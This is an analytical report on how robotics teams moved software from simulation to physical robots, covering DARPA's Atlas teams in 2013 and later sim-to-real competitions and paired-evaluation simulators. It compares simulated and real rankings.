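MIT received its Atlas on 12 August 2013 and ViGIR on 27 August, so each team had about four months before the Trials to make software written for Gazebo work on a 150-kilogram hydraulic robot. According to their detailed accounts, IHMC, MIT and ViGIR all kept their tools for showing operators the scene and planning the robot's movements, with modest changes. Software that needed an exact model of the robot's body caused far more trouble, and both MIT and ViGIR relied on Boston Dynamics' walking software at the Trials.

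### Clocks, lasers and false edges

In the simulator, the cameras, the laser scanner and the robot's joints shared one clock. On the physical Atlas, the sensor head had its own clock, according to *Using Human-Machine Teamwork to Perform Disaster Response with a Humanoid Robot* (2017), from the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition (IHMC). Placing a laser reading correctly requires the head's position at the moment the reading was taken. If the robot sways at 10 centimetres a second, a timing error of a tenth of a second shifts every point by a centimetre. IHMC altered the timing pulse that the head sent to the robot to include the head's internal time, so that its software could recalculate the difference between the two clocks every second.

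The laser scanner also turned on a spindle as it measured. *An Architecture for Online Affordance-based Perception and Whole-body Planning* (Fallon, Kuindersma and colleagues, 2014) reports that the scanner on MIT's robot made 40 sweeps a second, with 1,081 distance readings in each. Gazebo treated each sweep as a snapshot from one position, but the physical scanner moved during the sweep. IHMC estimated a separate position for each reading by interpolating between the start and end of the sweep, and ViGIR also converted each point separately.

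The real scanner also produced false points at the edges of objects, which the simulated scanner had not. A laser beam has some width, so it can land partly on a valve and partly on the wall behind it, and the scanner then returns a distance between the two. These false points trailed back from the rim to the wall, which made it hard to place a hand behind the rim. IHMC coloured the points by depth so that its operator could judge an object's thickness by eye, while ViGIR removed many of the false points with an existing open-source filter.

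Some problems appeared only outdoors in Florida. During practice, MIT's operators had listened through the robot's microphone to check that the drill was running. At the Trials, wind and crowd noise drowned out the drill, so they requested a sharp picture of its power button instead. Wind also repeatedly disturbed the start-up of the sensor that measures the robot's tilt and acceleration. MIT had expected harsh sunlight and relied mainly on the laser, but strong shadows still made the camera images hard for people to read.

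### Joint angles that were slightly wrong

A robot calculates its hand's position from its joint angles. In the virtual stage, those angles were almost exact. But Boston Dynamics had calibrated the physical arms only roughly, and IHMC found that the error in a joint's angle changed with the joint's position. The operator's screen therefore showed the arm slightly out of place, which matters far more for grasping a door handle than for walking.

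Each arm joint on MIT's robot had two position sensors, one on the hydraulic actuator and one on the limb. The first could be wrong by up to two degrees because of backlash, the play between connected parts. For a hand 80 centimetres from the joint, two degrees is nearly 3 centimetres. MIT used the sensors on the limbs and corrected their remaining errors by placing markers on the torso and hands, moving the arms into many poses and measuring the markers with motion-capture cameras. It then solved

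q* = arg min Σᵢ ‖φ(qᵢ + q) − xᵢ‖².

Here qᵢ is the set of joint angles the sensors reported in pose i, and xᵢ is the set of marker positions the cameras measured. The function φ converts joint angles into marker positions. The solution q* is the fixed set of corrections, one per joint, that brings the calculated and measured positions closest together. These corrections cut the error at the hand from more than 3 centimetres to about half a centimetre, depending on the pose. Switching the robot off and on could make the corrections inaccurate, so at each start an automatic routine moved the joints to known limits and updated them.

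IHMC calibrated the arms' joint readings by fixing a printed target to each arm and viewing it with the robot's own camera. The sum of the squared errors fell by a factor of 2,700, so the typical error fell about 52-fold. A lag remained between the reported angles and the target's position in the images. ViGIR found scale errors as well as fixed offsets, so the error in some readings grew as a joint turned.

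ViGIR's arm calibration was no longer valid once the robot reached Florida, and a last-minute hip repair left no time to redo it properly. Operators had to correct the hand's position by eye, which Kohlbrecher and colleagues give as one reason the team was slow.

### Friction, flexible limbs and weak knees

To test whether a simple speed-based rule like Gazebo's could describe friction in the real arm, ViGIR moved the joints at constant speeds and measured the torque. The friction curve had a different shape for each joint the team plotted. When the team held the current to a hydraulic valve constant, the torque still changed over time, and reversing the current gave a torque of a different size. The team concluded that a friction model based only on joint speed would not be good enough.

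ViGIR wrote a controller that coordinated the robot's whole body by calculating the force needed at every joint, but the team left it out of the Trials. In simulation, the controller let the robot balance on one leg while moving and push a cinder block across a table with a controlled force of just over 50 newtons. It needed an accurate model of the robot's masses and joints, which ViGIR had for the simulated Atlas but not for the real one, and measuring the real robot thoroughly would have taken too long.

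IHMC's controller also depended on an accurate model. The team found errors in the supplied masses, joint offsets and body shapes, and initially used temporary fixes for some of them. The main problem in the arms was static friction, which the simulated joints lacked. Direct position control of each joint was accurate but jerky, so IHMC switched to a mixture of position and force control, which was slightly less accurate but gave smoother movement and fewer accidental collisions.

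The legs had a related fault. Backlash, communication delays and slight bending of the limbs made the controller's measurements of the robot's movement late and inaccurate. The controller then corrected errors that had already changed, which made the robot shake. Filtering the sensor readings, allowing for backlash and reducing the controller's damping only partly helped. MIT had similar trouble with its speed readings, which the robot calculated from changes in position. Before MIT filtered them, the noise for some arm joints had a standard deviation of more than 3 radians (nearly half a turn) per second.

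Atlas's knees were weak and could give way if they bent too far under load. This was a particular danger in the debris task, where the robot had to crouch to reach pieces of wood. IHMC added software that limited how far a supporting knee could bend, depending on the load. In the terrain task, ViGIR's robot climbed to the top of the steps and then fell on the first step down. The team attributed the fall to the robot's knee.

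### Hands that broke

Software could do less to fix problems with the hands. IHMC chose hands made by iRobot, whose fingers close when motors pull on cables called tendons. The tendons wore through against an edge inside the hand, and the knots holding them failed. Rounding off the edge helped a lot, but IHMC had few spare hands and often had to stop practising while someone repaired one. It ended up using two hands for the debris, a hand and a metal hook for the wall, hose and valves, two hooks for the doors, and no hands for the terrain or ladder.

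ViGIR compared robot hands in a pull test. Each hand gripped an object tied to a table with a steel cable, and a robot arm pulled upwards until the grip failed. The iRobot hand was nearly twice as strong as a more dexterous one from Sandia National Laboratories, so ViGIR chose the iRobot hand. The team then found that the drill vibrated badly in this hand, and fitted spacers to the fingers to tighten the grip. At the Trials, the hand still slipped off the drill's trigger during the first cut, and the team scored no points on the wall task.

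MIT lost three minutes of its wall attempt when a hand failed to close because of damaged wiring, but it still earned all four points. Fallon and colleagues observe that nearly every Atlas team used plain hooks or pointers for some tasks. A team that had perfected delicate grasping in Gazebo would have gained little from it on those tasks.

### What the teams kept

The operator's side of the system transferred best. IHMC used the same basic method for walking in the virtual stage and the Trials, with small additions to the interface for placing and tilting individual footsteps on slanted cinder blocks. Given those additions, IHMC's statement that the interface "remained unchanged" is slightly too strong.

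IHMC's arm interface needed much more work, mainly because Gazebo had not reproduced the real robot's sensor errors. Operators now had to see how far the robot's reported position was from its actual position, so IHMC displayed the laser points that hit the robot's own arm. A gap between those points and the drawn arm showed the error.

MIT reused two important parts of its software from the simulated competition on the real Atlas without modification. One calculated the joint angles needed to reach a position while keeping the robot balanced, and the other built a height map of the ground. The team wrote or rebuilt other parts after Atlas arrived, including the interfaces for particular tasks and the tool for fitting models of objects to the laser data. It kept automatic footstep planning but stopped using a filter that marked ground as too steep or rough, because operators placed most of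 the steps on the difficult terrain themselves.

ViGIR lists its operator station, footstep and arm movement planners, grasping approach and low-bandwidth communication software as readily transferable. Transferring them still took considerable work because the physical robot accepted commands in a different format from the simulated one. TORC Robotics says ViGIR had to change its robot interface significantly and use completely different control settings for the simulated and physical robots. This falls well short of the hope that teams could run their simulation software almost unchanged.

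A method could also transfer but work less reliably than it had in simulation. ViGIR's footstep planner took the robot over a ramp and a low hurdle at the Trials. At the steps, noise in the laser data made it fail, and an operator had to plan each footstep by hand. It failed again at the first door, as it sometimes had in the laboratory when noise made the narrow doorway look blocked. The operator took over, but the robot's hook caught the door frame and the robot fell.

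MIT's communication software used the delay on the link to estimate how much data it could send, since DARPA had paired the fast connection with a short delay and the slow one with a long delay. During some runs, the organisers accidentally swapped the delays, so MIT's program sent too much data over the slow connection, and the robot's data reached the operators up to ten seconds late. The operators reduced their requests by hand and still earned full marks on the valves.

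These tools mattered because the human operators determined how quickly the robots worked. ViGIR's robot moved for less than half of its total task time at the Trials and spent most of the remaining time waiting for commands. In MIT's wall attempt, the robot moved for about 35 per cent of the time, including walking, while its operators approved four walking plans and 86 other movements. The virtual stage had therefore let teams practise the work that took most of the time on hardware, which was finding objects, checking plans and working with little data.

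Simulation also exposed ordinary software faults. IHMC wrote its controller in Java, which occasionally pauses a program to clear unused memory. During the virtual stage, these pauses made the controller miss deadlines. For the physical robot, IHMC reserved enough memory to avoid a pause during a 30-minute run and set aside two processor cores for control. After a short warm-up, the controller no longer missed deadlines.

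### What they left behind

Getting into the vehicle is the clearest example of a skill that worked only in the simulator. ViGIR's technique got the simulated robot into its seat, but Kohlbrecher and colleagues say it could not work on a real robot. MIT's scripted jump, which Tedrake and colleagues describe, left even the simulated robot unable to drive. Teams could try a jump like this in simulation because nobody had to repair the robot after a bad landing.

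These three teams scored no points for driving at the Trials in December, although driving had accounted for a third of the available points in the virtual competition. IHMC and ViGIR skipped the task, ViGIR partly because it feared damaging the robot, and MIT drove about half the course before time ran out.

Methods for recovering from falls also lost most of their value. IHMC had prepared scripts for rolling over, crawling and standing up, and MIT could switch its simulated robot to crawling if it seemed unlikely to stand again. At the Trials, a fall usually led to an intervention, with a penalty of at least five minutes while the crew reset the robot, so avoiding falls helped teams far more than being able to recover from them.

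### Which software walked the robot

Boston Dynamics supplied its own balancing and walking software with each physical Atlas. A team could either send the robot a list of footsteps and let this software do the rest, or control all 28 joints itself.

| Team | Walking software in the virtual stage | Walking software at the Trials |
|---|---|---|
| IHMC | Its own | Its own, after qualifying with Boston Dynamics' |
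| MIT | Its own | Boston Dynamics' |
| ViGIR | Boston Dynamics' version for the simulator | Boston Dynamics' |
| WPI, TRACLabs, TROOPER, HKU | Not established | Not established |

The entry for IHMC at the Trials is a strong inference, because the report never states outright which controller ran there. IHMC's own controller was not ready in time for the qualifying test before the event. A separate group connected IHMC's interface to Boston Dynamics' controller, and the team qualified that way. The report then describes months of work on IHMC's own walking controller and discusses its knee failures at the Trials.

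Even IHMC, which won the virtual stage, could not get its walking software ready for hardware by the first deadline and used Boston Dynamics' software instead. The team later used that software to diagnose faults, restarting the robot with it when the robot behaved oddly. If the fault disappeared, the cause was probably a bug in IHMC's program, and if it remained, the team suspected the hardware.

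MIT's case matters most for interpreting the virtual scores. Its own controller had helped the simulated robot complete the walking course in all five runs. In December, MIT walked the physical robot with Boston Dynamics' slower stepping mode instead, and scored three points on the terrain. The team was still moving its own controller to Atlas in March 2014. Because MIT used different programs on the two walking courses, its good results on both are little evidence of whether its simulated walking would have worked on hardware.

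ViGIR used Boston Dynamics' walking software both in simulation and on the real Atlas, so how well its robot walked in either reflected Boston Dynamics' work as well as its own. The accounts of IHMC, MIT and ViGIR do not show which walking software the other four Atlas teams used. If several of them also switched to Boston Dynamics' controller, their walking would have become more alike at the Trials, and differences between teams would have depended more on planning and operators.

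ViGIR's scores by task fit that reading. Kohlbrecher and colleagues report that it scored four points on the valves, two on the hose, one each on the terrain and ladder, and none elsewhere. Adding ViGIR to the five Atlas teams with complete task records leaves the Spearman correlation between the virtual total and scores on the three matching tasks at 0.97, and raises the correlation for the other five tasks from 0.70 to 0.83. The virtual total predicted performance almost as well on tasks the simulator didn't include as on tasks it did, although six teams are too few to measure the difference reliably.

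### Gazebo after the virtual stage

Teams used the simulator less once they had a real robot, although being able to compare the two could have made it more useful. IHMC had its own simulator and wanted Gazebo mainly because it handled collisions better. To benefit from this, IHMC needed Gazebo to simulate the iRobot hands, which the standard release never included. IHMC therefore had to combine several unfinished versions of the software and repeat the work when they changed.

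When IHMC added hands to the simulated robot, it became unstable. Errors in the finger joints also turned the fingertips the wrong way. Gazebo was sometimes stable enough for some walking tests, but IHMC never managed to use it to practise manipulation, which most of the Trials tasks required.

ViGIR needed the simulator more because its members worked up to nine time zones apart and shared one Atlas. Those without access to it used Gazebo to test the logic of their programs, the interface and the order of steps in a task. The group at the Virginia laboratory tuned the controls on the real robot. TORC Robotics calls the simulator's accuracy a significant disappointment and blames poor coordination between its developers and Boston Dynamics, which did not update a private library that the simulator needed. The updated robot model could not walk in Gazebo until spring 2015. It also swayed so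 much while using its arms that testers had to pin its hip in place.

A ladder project failed for a similar reason. Visiting researchers from LIRMM, a French robotics laboratory, brought a planning method that had worked on another humanoid, HRP-2. The method could not handle the errors in Gazebo's model of Atlas. ViGIR had no better model and no time to make one, so it did not use the method at the Trials.

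After the Finals, IHMC found a more productive way to combine its own simulator with the robot. When Atlas failed at something, the team tried to reproduce the failure in simulation. If the simulated robot did not fail, the team changed the simulator until it did. The team then kept that case as a permanent test, improved the controller until it passed, and checked the result on Atlas. Each hardware failure made later simulated tests more trustworthy. No team could have done this in June 2013, because none had yet run a real Atlas.

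### Rehearsal on physical mock-ups

IHMC relied heavily on physical rehearsal before the Trials. It built copies of every task except driving from DARPA's specifications, mounted them on platforms and pallets, and varied them between attempts. It also bought the network equipment DARPA had specified. The team performed each of these tasks except the ladder at least once.

IHMC's rehearsals led to a forecast of 19 points, and the team scored 20. Its share of the virtual points would have implied a much less accurate forecast of about 28. The team also learned from rehearsing why it would lose points. For example, it knew that it could clear the debris but not within half an hour.

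The forecast total looks more accurate than the individual task forecasts because the errors on the hose and the valves partly cancelled. One attempt at each task is also too few to tell whether the expected scores were right on average.

This forecast may also reflect hindsight. IHMC's final report appeared more than three years after the Trials. References to "the last quarter" suggest that some of the text was written much closer to the event, but the report gives the forecast alongside the results, and people who know a score can easily remember having expected something close to it.

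The report is also inconsistent about details. It attributes the fall at the valves to the operators in one place, but elsewhere lists it among knee failures that happened at normal height and were hard to explain. Its table of virtual runs records that the robot fell under a table during the hose task, got up and finished, but the accompanying text, apparently about the same run, says the robot was stuck there until time ran out.

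Teams' accounts of one another also conflict. TORC Robotics says no Atlas team attached the hose at the Trials, but the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition (IHMC) says it received four points for doing so. The official score supports IHMC's account, because the third point required attaching the hose.

ViGIR's experience is the best reason not to generalise from IHMC's forecast. ViGIR's robot had walked through the practice door many times in the laboratory, but at the Trials it fell twice at the first door and scored nothing. It had worked reliably in Virginia before its hip began to fail in Florida. Its operators, who were also the team's main programmers, had found little time to train. Practising on the real robot removed the gap between simulation and hardware, but the robot and its operators could still change between the laboratory and the competition.

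## Other competitions with a simulated and a physical stage

Later competitions have not repeated the close agreement of the DARPA Robotics Challenge, where the virtual ranking had a correlation of 0.83 with the Trials. In three 2026 contests for learned policies, the rank correlations between simulation and the final on real robots were −0.77, −0.46 and 0.03. Each correlation is based on only six teams, and the teams in all three contests retrained their policies before the final. In the one contest known to have run identical programs in both stages, the finalists ranked in the same order in both, but each had only three attempts on the robot.

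The correlations below are original calculations from published scores, again using Spearman's method.

### HomeRobot: identical programs in both stages

*Towards Open-World Mobile Manipulation in Homes* (Yenamandra, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2024) describes the HomeRobot challenge, held at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2023. A robot had to find a named object in an unfamiliar home and carry it to a named type of furniture. Teams submitted Docker images, packages that contain a program and everything it needs to run. The organisers ran these images in Habitat, a simulator of furnished homes, and later ran the finalists' images on a Stretch, a light wheeled robot with one arm. None of the finalists had a Stretch to practise on.

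Sixty-one teams entered the simulated stage, and the top three advanced to the physical stage. Each program was tested on 250 tasks in simulation, but each finalist had only three attempts in a real apartment, moving a cup, a toy animal and a toy lemon. The organisers also tested two example programs of their own, one that followed hand-written rules and one trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards a program for successful actions.

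| Program | Success in simulation | Success on the robot |
|---|---|---|
| UniTeam | 10.8% | 33.3% |
| Rulai | 3.2% | 0% |
| KuzHum | 2.4% | 0% |
| Organisers' rule-based example | 0.8% | 33.3% |
| Organisers' learned example | 0.0% | 66.6% |

The finalists' success rates did not drop meaningfully on hardware. A program that succeeds 10.8 per cent of the time has a 29 per cent chance of at least one success in three attempts, so UniTeam's single success fits its simulated rate, and the other two teams' failures also fit theirs. The organisers concluded that simulation had been predictive, because the winner in simulation was the only finalist to complete the task on the robot.

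Including their own two example programs changes the correlation between simulated and physical results from 0.87 for three programs to −0.53 for five. The learned example failed all 250 simulated tasks but had the best result on the robot, apparently two successes in three attempts. Even if its true success rate were 1.2 per cent, about the highest that 250 failures leave plausible, the chance of that result would be only about 1 in 2,300.

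Yenamandra and colleagues say that recognising unfamiliar objects was a major problem for every team, and the three objects in the apartment may have been easy to recognise. That could explain a higher success rate for all the programs, but not why the program that did worst in simulation did best on the robot. Habitat also did not simulate the gripper's contact with objects. A single command picked them up, so a program's simulated score did not measure how well it could grasp.

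A simulator can also make a task harder than it is in reality. At the 2024 Robotic Sim2Real Competition, one team's robot stacked 22 of 30 blocks representing minerals in simulation and six of six in reality, according to *Robotic Sim-to-Real Transfer for Long-Horizon Pick-and-Place Tasks in the Robotic Sim2Real Competition* (2025). The team blamed the simulator's handling of collisions, which made stacked blocks jitter and fall. That is plausible, but the difference could also be due to chance, since a robot with a success rate of 22 in 30 would stack six out of six about 16 per cent of the time.

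### SubT: two contests side by side

DARPA ran its Subterranean Challenge (SubT) from 2018 to 2021. Robots searched tunnels, underground urban spaces and caves for objects such as phones and backpacks, and earned a point for each one they identified and located to within five metres. Teams could enter a physical contest, a virtual one or both, so virtual scores did not decide who could compete with real robots. SubT therefore avoids the range restriction that complicates the DARPA Robotics Challenge results.

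For the September 2021 final, DARPA (2021) lists eight physical teams and nine virtual ones. Four teams competed in both.

| Team | Virtual points | Virtual place (of 9) | Physical points | Physical place (of 8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTU-CRAS-NORLAB | 215 | 2 | 7 | 6 |
| Coordinated Robotics | 212 | 3 | 2 | 7= |
| Robotika | 135 | 5 | 2 | 7= |
| MARBLE | 30 | 7 | 18 | 3 |

The correlation for these four teams is −0.32, and it is negative because of MARBLE. The other three teams finished in the same order in both competitions, apart from the tie. MARBLE had DARPA funding for its physical entry but paid for its virtual one itself, so it may have put most of its effort into its physical robots. In the physical competition, all six DARPA-funded teams scored at least seven points, while Coordinated Robotics and Robotika, which were self-funded, scored two each.

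Those two teams also competed in both contests at two earlier events. Coordinated Robotics outscored Robotika in simulation by 50 points to 9 in the Tunnel Circuit and 115 to 21 in the Urban Circuit, according to Robohub's *Exploring the DARPA SubTerranean Challenge* (2020). With physical robots, it lost 2 to 0 in the Tunnel Circuit and won 4 to 2 in the Urban Circuit. Its large leads in simulation did not give it a consistent advantage with physical robots.

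The virtual final included a copy of the physical final's course. Over three runs on the copy, Coordinated Robotics scored 20 points and CTU-CRAS-NORLAB, a Czech-led team, scored 17, according to *UAVs Beneath the Surface* (2022). On the real course, CTU-CRAS-NORLAB beat Coordinated Robotics 7 to 2. Differences in robots and software could explain the reversal, since the layout was the same.

The Czech-led team, for example, tracked its drones' positions differently in the virtual and physical contests. Propeller vibration and gusts of wind did not affect the simulated motion sensors, so in simulation the team could use a more precise method that relied on them. It controlled the simulated drones by setting their speed, and the real ones through finer commands for how fast they should tilt and turn. In the physical contest, a human operator reported the objects found, but the virtual contest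 allowed no human help, so the team wrote a program to choose which finds to report.

*System for multi-robotic exploration of underground environments CTU-CRAS-NORLAB* (2021) reports that the team drove its simulated Husky ground robots much faster than it dared to drive the real ones, because a simulated collision could not break an expensive sensor. Drones were the team's best searchers in the virtual final, but in the physical final one of its three drones hit a ground robot, another hit a metal rod, and the third hovered in a corridor until its battery ran out.

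### RoCo: the simulation leaders scored zero

The 2026 contests are more directly relevant to learned policies. In the RoCo Challenge at AAAI 2026, an artificial intelligence conference, two-armed robots had to assemble a gearbox. More than 60 teams took part. The simulated round ran in NVIDIA's Isaac Sim, and the final used a physical Galaxea R1 Lite robot in Singapore. *RoCo Challenge at AAAI 2026* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports scores from both rounds for the top six teams on the final leaderboard.

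| Team | Simulation score (of 1) | Place among the six | Robot score (of 1) | Place among the six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HD-Robo | 0.256 | 1 | 0 | 4= |
| K-Lee-gends | 0.184 | 2 | 0 | 4= |
| IIGroup | 0.126 | 3 | 0.344 | 1 |
| Real2RealGap | 0.040 | 4 | 0 | 4= |
| RoboCola | 0.038 | 5 | 0.139 | 2 |
| Show Me Robot | 0.037 | 6 | 0.122 | 3 |

The organisers call this a "Sim-to-Real Cliff" and say many teams scored highly in simulation, but the best simulated score on the list was about a quarter of the maximum. Every team that scored at all on the robot did better there than in simulation. The robot's tasks were simpler, as it had to fit only the planet gears, while the full assembly in simulation required three planet gears, a sun gear and a ring gear. Teams also received more than 300 demonstrations recorded on the real hardware, so their final policies did not depend only on simulated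 training.

Liu and colleagues attribute the reversal to the type of software. The two teams that led in simulation used separate modules for seeing and moving, and these could not handle the real robot's delays and mechanical tolerances. The three teams that scored on the robot used vision-language-action models (VLAs), single neural networks that turn camera images and an instruction into movements. This explanation fits the results, but finalists had only a few hours to install and test their software on the robot, so a zero on every task could also have come from a fault that the team would have fixed with another day.

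### REAL-I: two physical tests that disagreed

The REAL-I Challenge, held with the robotics conference ICRA in 2026, had a simulated stage, a test on real Kuavo humanoid robots, and a final at the conference. The weighted points in the table come from *How to Better Train VLAs* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026).

| Team | Simulation (of 20) | Real-robot stage (of 30) | Final on site (of 50) |
|---|---|---|---|
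| Youth2Real | 18.8 | 16.0 | 17.6 |
| mcg | 18.5 | 13.2 | 19.4 |
| DuanYanWuPing | 16.9 | 15.0 | 24.7 |
| NUS-CLEAR | 16.7 | 20.0 | 34.3 |
| RCL-Lab | 15.5 | 20.6 | 33.0 |
| Deeptouch.ai | 7.3 | 11.0 | 30.8 |

The two best teams in simulation finished last in the final, and the correlation between simulation and final rankings is −0.77. A negative correlation this strong would occur 5 per cent of the time if the rankings were unrelated, so this is only weak evidence that the simulated stage favoured teams that would do worse in the final. The correlation between simulation and the first real-robot stage is 0.03.

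The simulated tasks were sorting toys, weighing parcels and sorting parts, while the physical ones involved turning over metal parts, handling bottles and scanning packages. Every stage used the same software interface, but teams trained on new data between stages. Wang and colleagues describe the simulated stage partly as a check that teams could use the data and software correctly. It may have worked well for that purpose even if it was no use for predicting performance on physical robots.

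The two physical stages had the same three tasks, but their correlation is only 0.43. The final had different lighting, table layouts and robot set-ups, and NUS-CLEAR had only about 100 demonstrations from the new site to adapt its policy, compared with about 1,000 for the previous stage. Deeptouch.ai rose from last to third. Since the first physical stage in this contest predicted the second poorly, a simulated stage with different tasks was unlikely to predict physical results well.

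### LeHome: a narrow field of finalists

The task in the LeHome Challenge, also at ICRA 2026, was to fold children's clothes. Sixty-two teams submitted policies for the simulated round, which used Isaac Sim, and the organisers invited the top eight to compete in Vienna on a pair of inexpensive robot arms. *Learning to Fold* (Larchenko, 2026) gives scores for six teams that completed the robot round.

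| Team | Success in simulation | Place (of 62) | Robot points (of 1,080) | Robot place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ilya (Larchenko) | 79.63% | 1 | 865 | 2 |
| Shubham @ Vorwerk | 73.50% | 2 | 470 | 6 |
| Dum-E | 73.38% | 3 | 762.5 | 3 |
| SCUT-Unlimited | 73.13% | 4 | 635 | 4 |
| sZs | 69.63% | 6 | 895 | 1 |
| sisigakgak | 65.50% | 8 | 570 | 5 |

The correlation is 0.03, but two teams account for nearly all of the disagreement. Among the six, Shubham @ Vorwerk fell from second place to last, and sZs rose from fifth to first. The other four finished in the same order relative to each other as in simulation.

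Most of these teams had also scored close together in simulation. Each simulated score came from 800 folds, which gives a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points if the folds are independent. Repeated attempts at the same garment are probably not independent, so the true error may be larger. The teams in second, third and fourth place were within 0.4 points of one another. Second and sixth place were almost four points apart, which is still less than twice the standard error of the difference between two scores.

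Larchenko's own entry shows why a policy that does well in simulation may need retraining for a physical robot. The policy shrank each camera image from 640 by 480 pixels to 224 by 224. When Larchenko did this in two steps instead of one, the images looked almost the same to a person, but the policy's success rate in simulation fell significantly. The policy had come to depend on fine details of the simulator's images that a real camera would not reproduce, and it did not work on the robot without retraining.

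Larchenko had about three months for the simulated round and little more than a week for the robot. The retrained policy started from a slightly earlier version, because the latest one was the most specialised to the simulator. The new training mix was 60 per cent real demonstrations from the organisers, 30 per cent Larchenko's recordings on a home robot, and only 10 per cent simulated folds. The robot score is therefore weak evidence about the policy that won the simulated round.

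A software error may also have made the method perform worse in the final, where it took second place. An update to a software library had changed the units for joint positions, which made the positions wrong by roughly 10 per cent. Larchenko found the problem two days before the deadline.

### Why the order changed

Combining the three 2026 correlations with Fisher's approximation gives about −0.46, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.82 to 0.16. This estimate is rough because the groups are very small and the contests differed greatly. Still, a correlation as high as 0.83 is far outside the interval, so one should not expect other contests that move from simulation to hardware to repeat the Robotics Challenge result.

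The way organisers publish results may exaggerate the disagreement between simulated and physical scores. RoCo and REAL-I both rank teams by a combined score from all stages. A team that did badly in simulation can rank near the top only by doing well on the robot, and vice versa, so the two scores can look opposed among the top teams even when they are unrelated across the whole field. This cannot have mattered much in RoCo. The sixth team's combined score was only 0.012 out of 1, so any team ranked below it scored almost nothing in either stage. It could matter more in REAL-I if the published list omits some finalists, because the sixth team there scored 49 out of 100.

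These contests also bear on whether team ability explains the Robotics Challenge result. The leaders in simulation did not do well on physical robots in 2026, which suggests that ability alone is not enough. But the Atlas teams had about four months with their robots before the Trials, long enough for good engineers to find and fix what the simulator had missed. The 2026 finalists had far less time with the hardware, and some could not practise on the robot used to score them. Their policies also had to act without an operator who could notice and correct a misplaced hand. Capable teams may need time and human control to do well on hardware, although no contest has tested this directly.

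### Larger contests without paired rankings

The largest recent contests provide less data for comparing simulated and physical performance. The first AgiBot World Challenge, at the robotics conference IROS in 2025, attracted 431 teams across two tracks. In the manipulation track, 11 teams advanced from an online simulated round to a final on physical robots, according to AAP's *AgiBot Robotics Debuted at IROS 2025, the AgiBot World Challenge Concluded Successfully* (2025). Robotics and Automation News (2025) lists AIR-DREAM, Notonlysim and Firebot as the track's top three, but assessing how well the simulated round predicted the final results would require the online rankings of all 11 teams.

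The 2026 edition drew 526 teams and consisted of an automated online round followed by a final on AgiBot's G2 humanoid, according to The Robot Report. AgiBot, which sells robots, presented the event as a move beyond simulation scores. Its simulator can support a proper comparison between simulated and physical performance. Outside the competition, *Genie Sim Benchmark* (2026) matches simulated and real layouts one by one for 22 combinations of robot and task.

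In the Real Robot Challenge of 2020 and 2021, teams needed promising results in simulation before they could attempt the same task on real three-fingered robots. *Real Robot Challenge* (2021) says they could build on their simulated work. This design can show whether a simulator helps teams prepare, but the physical results of teams that kept improving their software cannot show whether the original simulated ranking was accurate.

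### All the contests compared

The table first lists contests that carried software over from the simulated stage to the physical one. A dash means no figure is available for comparison. The correlation for the DARPA Robotics Challenge is with results at the Trials, and the correlation for REAL-I is with results at the on-site final.

| Contest | Software on the robot | Teams in simulation | Teams compared in both stages | Rank correlation |
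|---|---|---|---|---|
| HomeRobot, 2023 | Unchanged | 61 | 3 | 0.87 |
| Robotic Sim2Real Competition, 2024 | Apparently the same system | – | 1 | – |
| DARPA Robotics Challenge, 2013 | Partly rebuilt | 22 | 7 | 0.83 |
| SubT final, 2021 | Separate versions for each contest | 9 | 4 | −0.32 |
| RoCo, 2026 | Trained on real data for changed tasks | More than 60 | 6 | −0.46 |
| REAL-I, 2026 | Retrained for different tasks | – | 6 | −0.77 |
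| LeHome, 2026 | Retrained, at least by the simulated winner | 62 | 6 | 0.03 |
| Real Robot Challenge, 2020–2021 | Developed further | – | – | – |
| AgiBot World Challenge, 2025 | – | 431 in two tracks | 11 finalists in one track | – |
| AgiBot World Challenge, 2026 | – | 526 in two tracks | – | – |

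## How well today's simulators rank robot policies

In most of these competitions, teams changed their software between the simulated stage and the physical one. Researchers who study simulators now avoid this problem through paired evaluation, in which they run the same policies in a real scene and a simulated copy, from matching starting positions, and calculate how closely the results agree. Several groups report correlations above 0.9, higher than the correlation between the virtual stage and the Trials. But they tested between three and eight policies, some far weaker than others, and some groups first trained the policies further in the simulator.

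### Robots that slid along walls

Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2020) reported an early paired test in *Sim2Real Predictivity*, in which robots had to drive to a given point indoors. They scanned a laboratory to make a virtual copy and ran nine navigation policies in both. In the simulator, a robot that hit a wall slid along it, whereas the real robot stopped. Through trial and error, the policies had learned to use the sliding to take short cuts through gaps that a real robot could not pass.

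With the simulator's original settings, the correlation between simulated and real success was 0.18. Changing the settings, including the one that allowed sliding, raised it to 0.844. The researchers needed real results to find the better settings, so 0.844 may be somewhat too high for new policies.

MIT's scripted jump into the vehicle in 2013 also exploited a simulator, but engineers had to think of it. Trial-and-error training finds such tricks automatically because it reinforces any behaviour that earns points.

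Most policies in current tests learned from recordings of people operating real robots, so they could not have learned to exploit a simulator's faults. That risk arises when researchers generate training data in simulation. *DREAM* (Sato, Matsushima and colleagues, 2026) generates demonstrations in a reconstructed workspace and discards any in which the robot drags an object along the table, knocks its target before grasping it or moves a joint too fast. Without this filter, a policy could learn movements that succeed only in the simulator.

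Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024) brought paired evaluation to robot arms with SIMPLER, a set of simulated scenes described in *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*. They identified how the scene looked and how the arm responded to commands as the two main sources of disagreement between simulated and real results. They also introduced MMRV, the measure of how serious a simulator's ranking mistakes are. To make the scenes look real, SIMPLER pastes the simulated robot and objects over a photograph of the real background. This works only while the camera stays still, but many newer policies also use a camera on the robot's wrist.

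### Rebuilding a real scene from a video

*PolaRiS* solves the camera problem by reconstructing the whole scene in three dimensions. The process has six steps:

1. A person films the scene and the robot separately, with a printed calibration board in view. The board gives the software the true scale and orientation. A video takes two to five minutes.
2. Software works out where the camera was in each frame. It then represents the scene as a large number of small, flat, coloured discs, and adjusts their positions, angles, sizes, colours and transparency until the rendered images match the video. This technique is called Gaussian splatting.
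3. The software derives solid surfaces from the discs. The simulator, NVIDIA's Isaac Sim, uses the surfaces to calculate contact, while the discs provide the images that the policy sees.
4. The software attaches the robot's discs to the sections of its arm, so that they move when the joints move.
5. A generative model turns photographs of each movable object into a three-dimensional shape.
6. A person arranges the objects and defines what counts as success.

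Building a new scene typically takes less than an hour, including less than 20 minutes of human work. The physics gets much less attention than the appearance. Friction and other contact settings stay at the simulator's defaults, and the user can estimate each object's mass.

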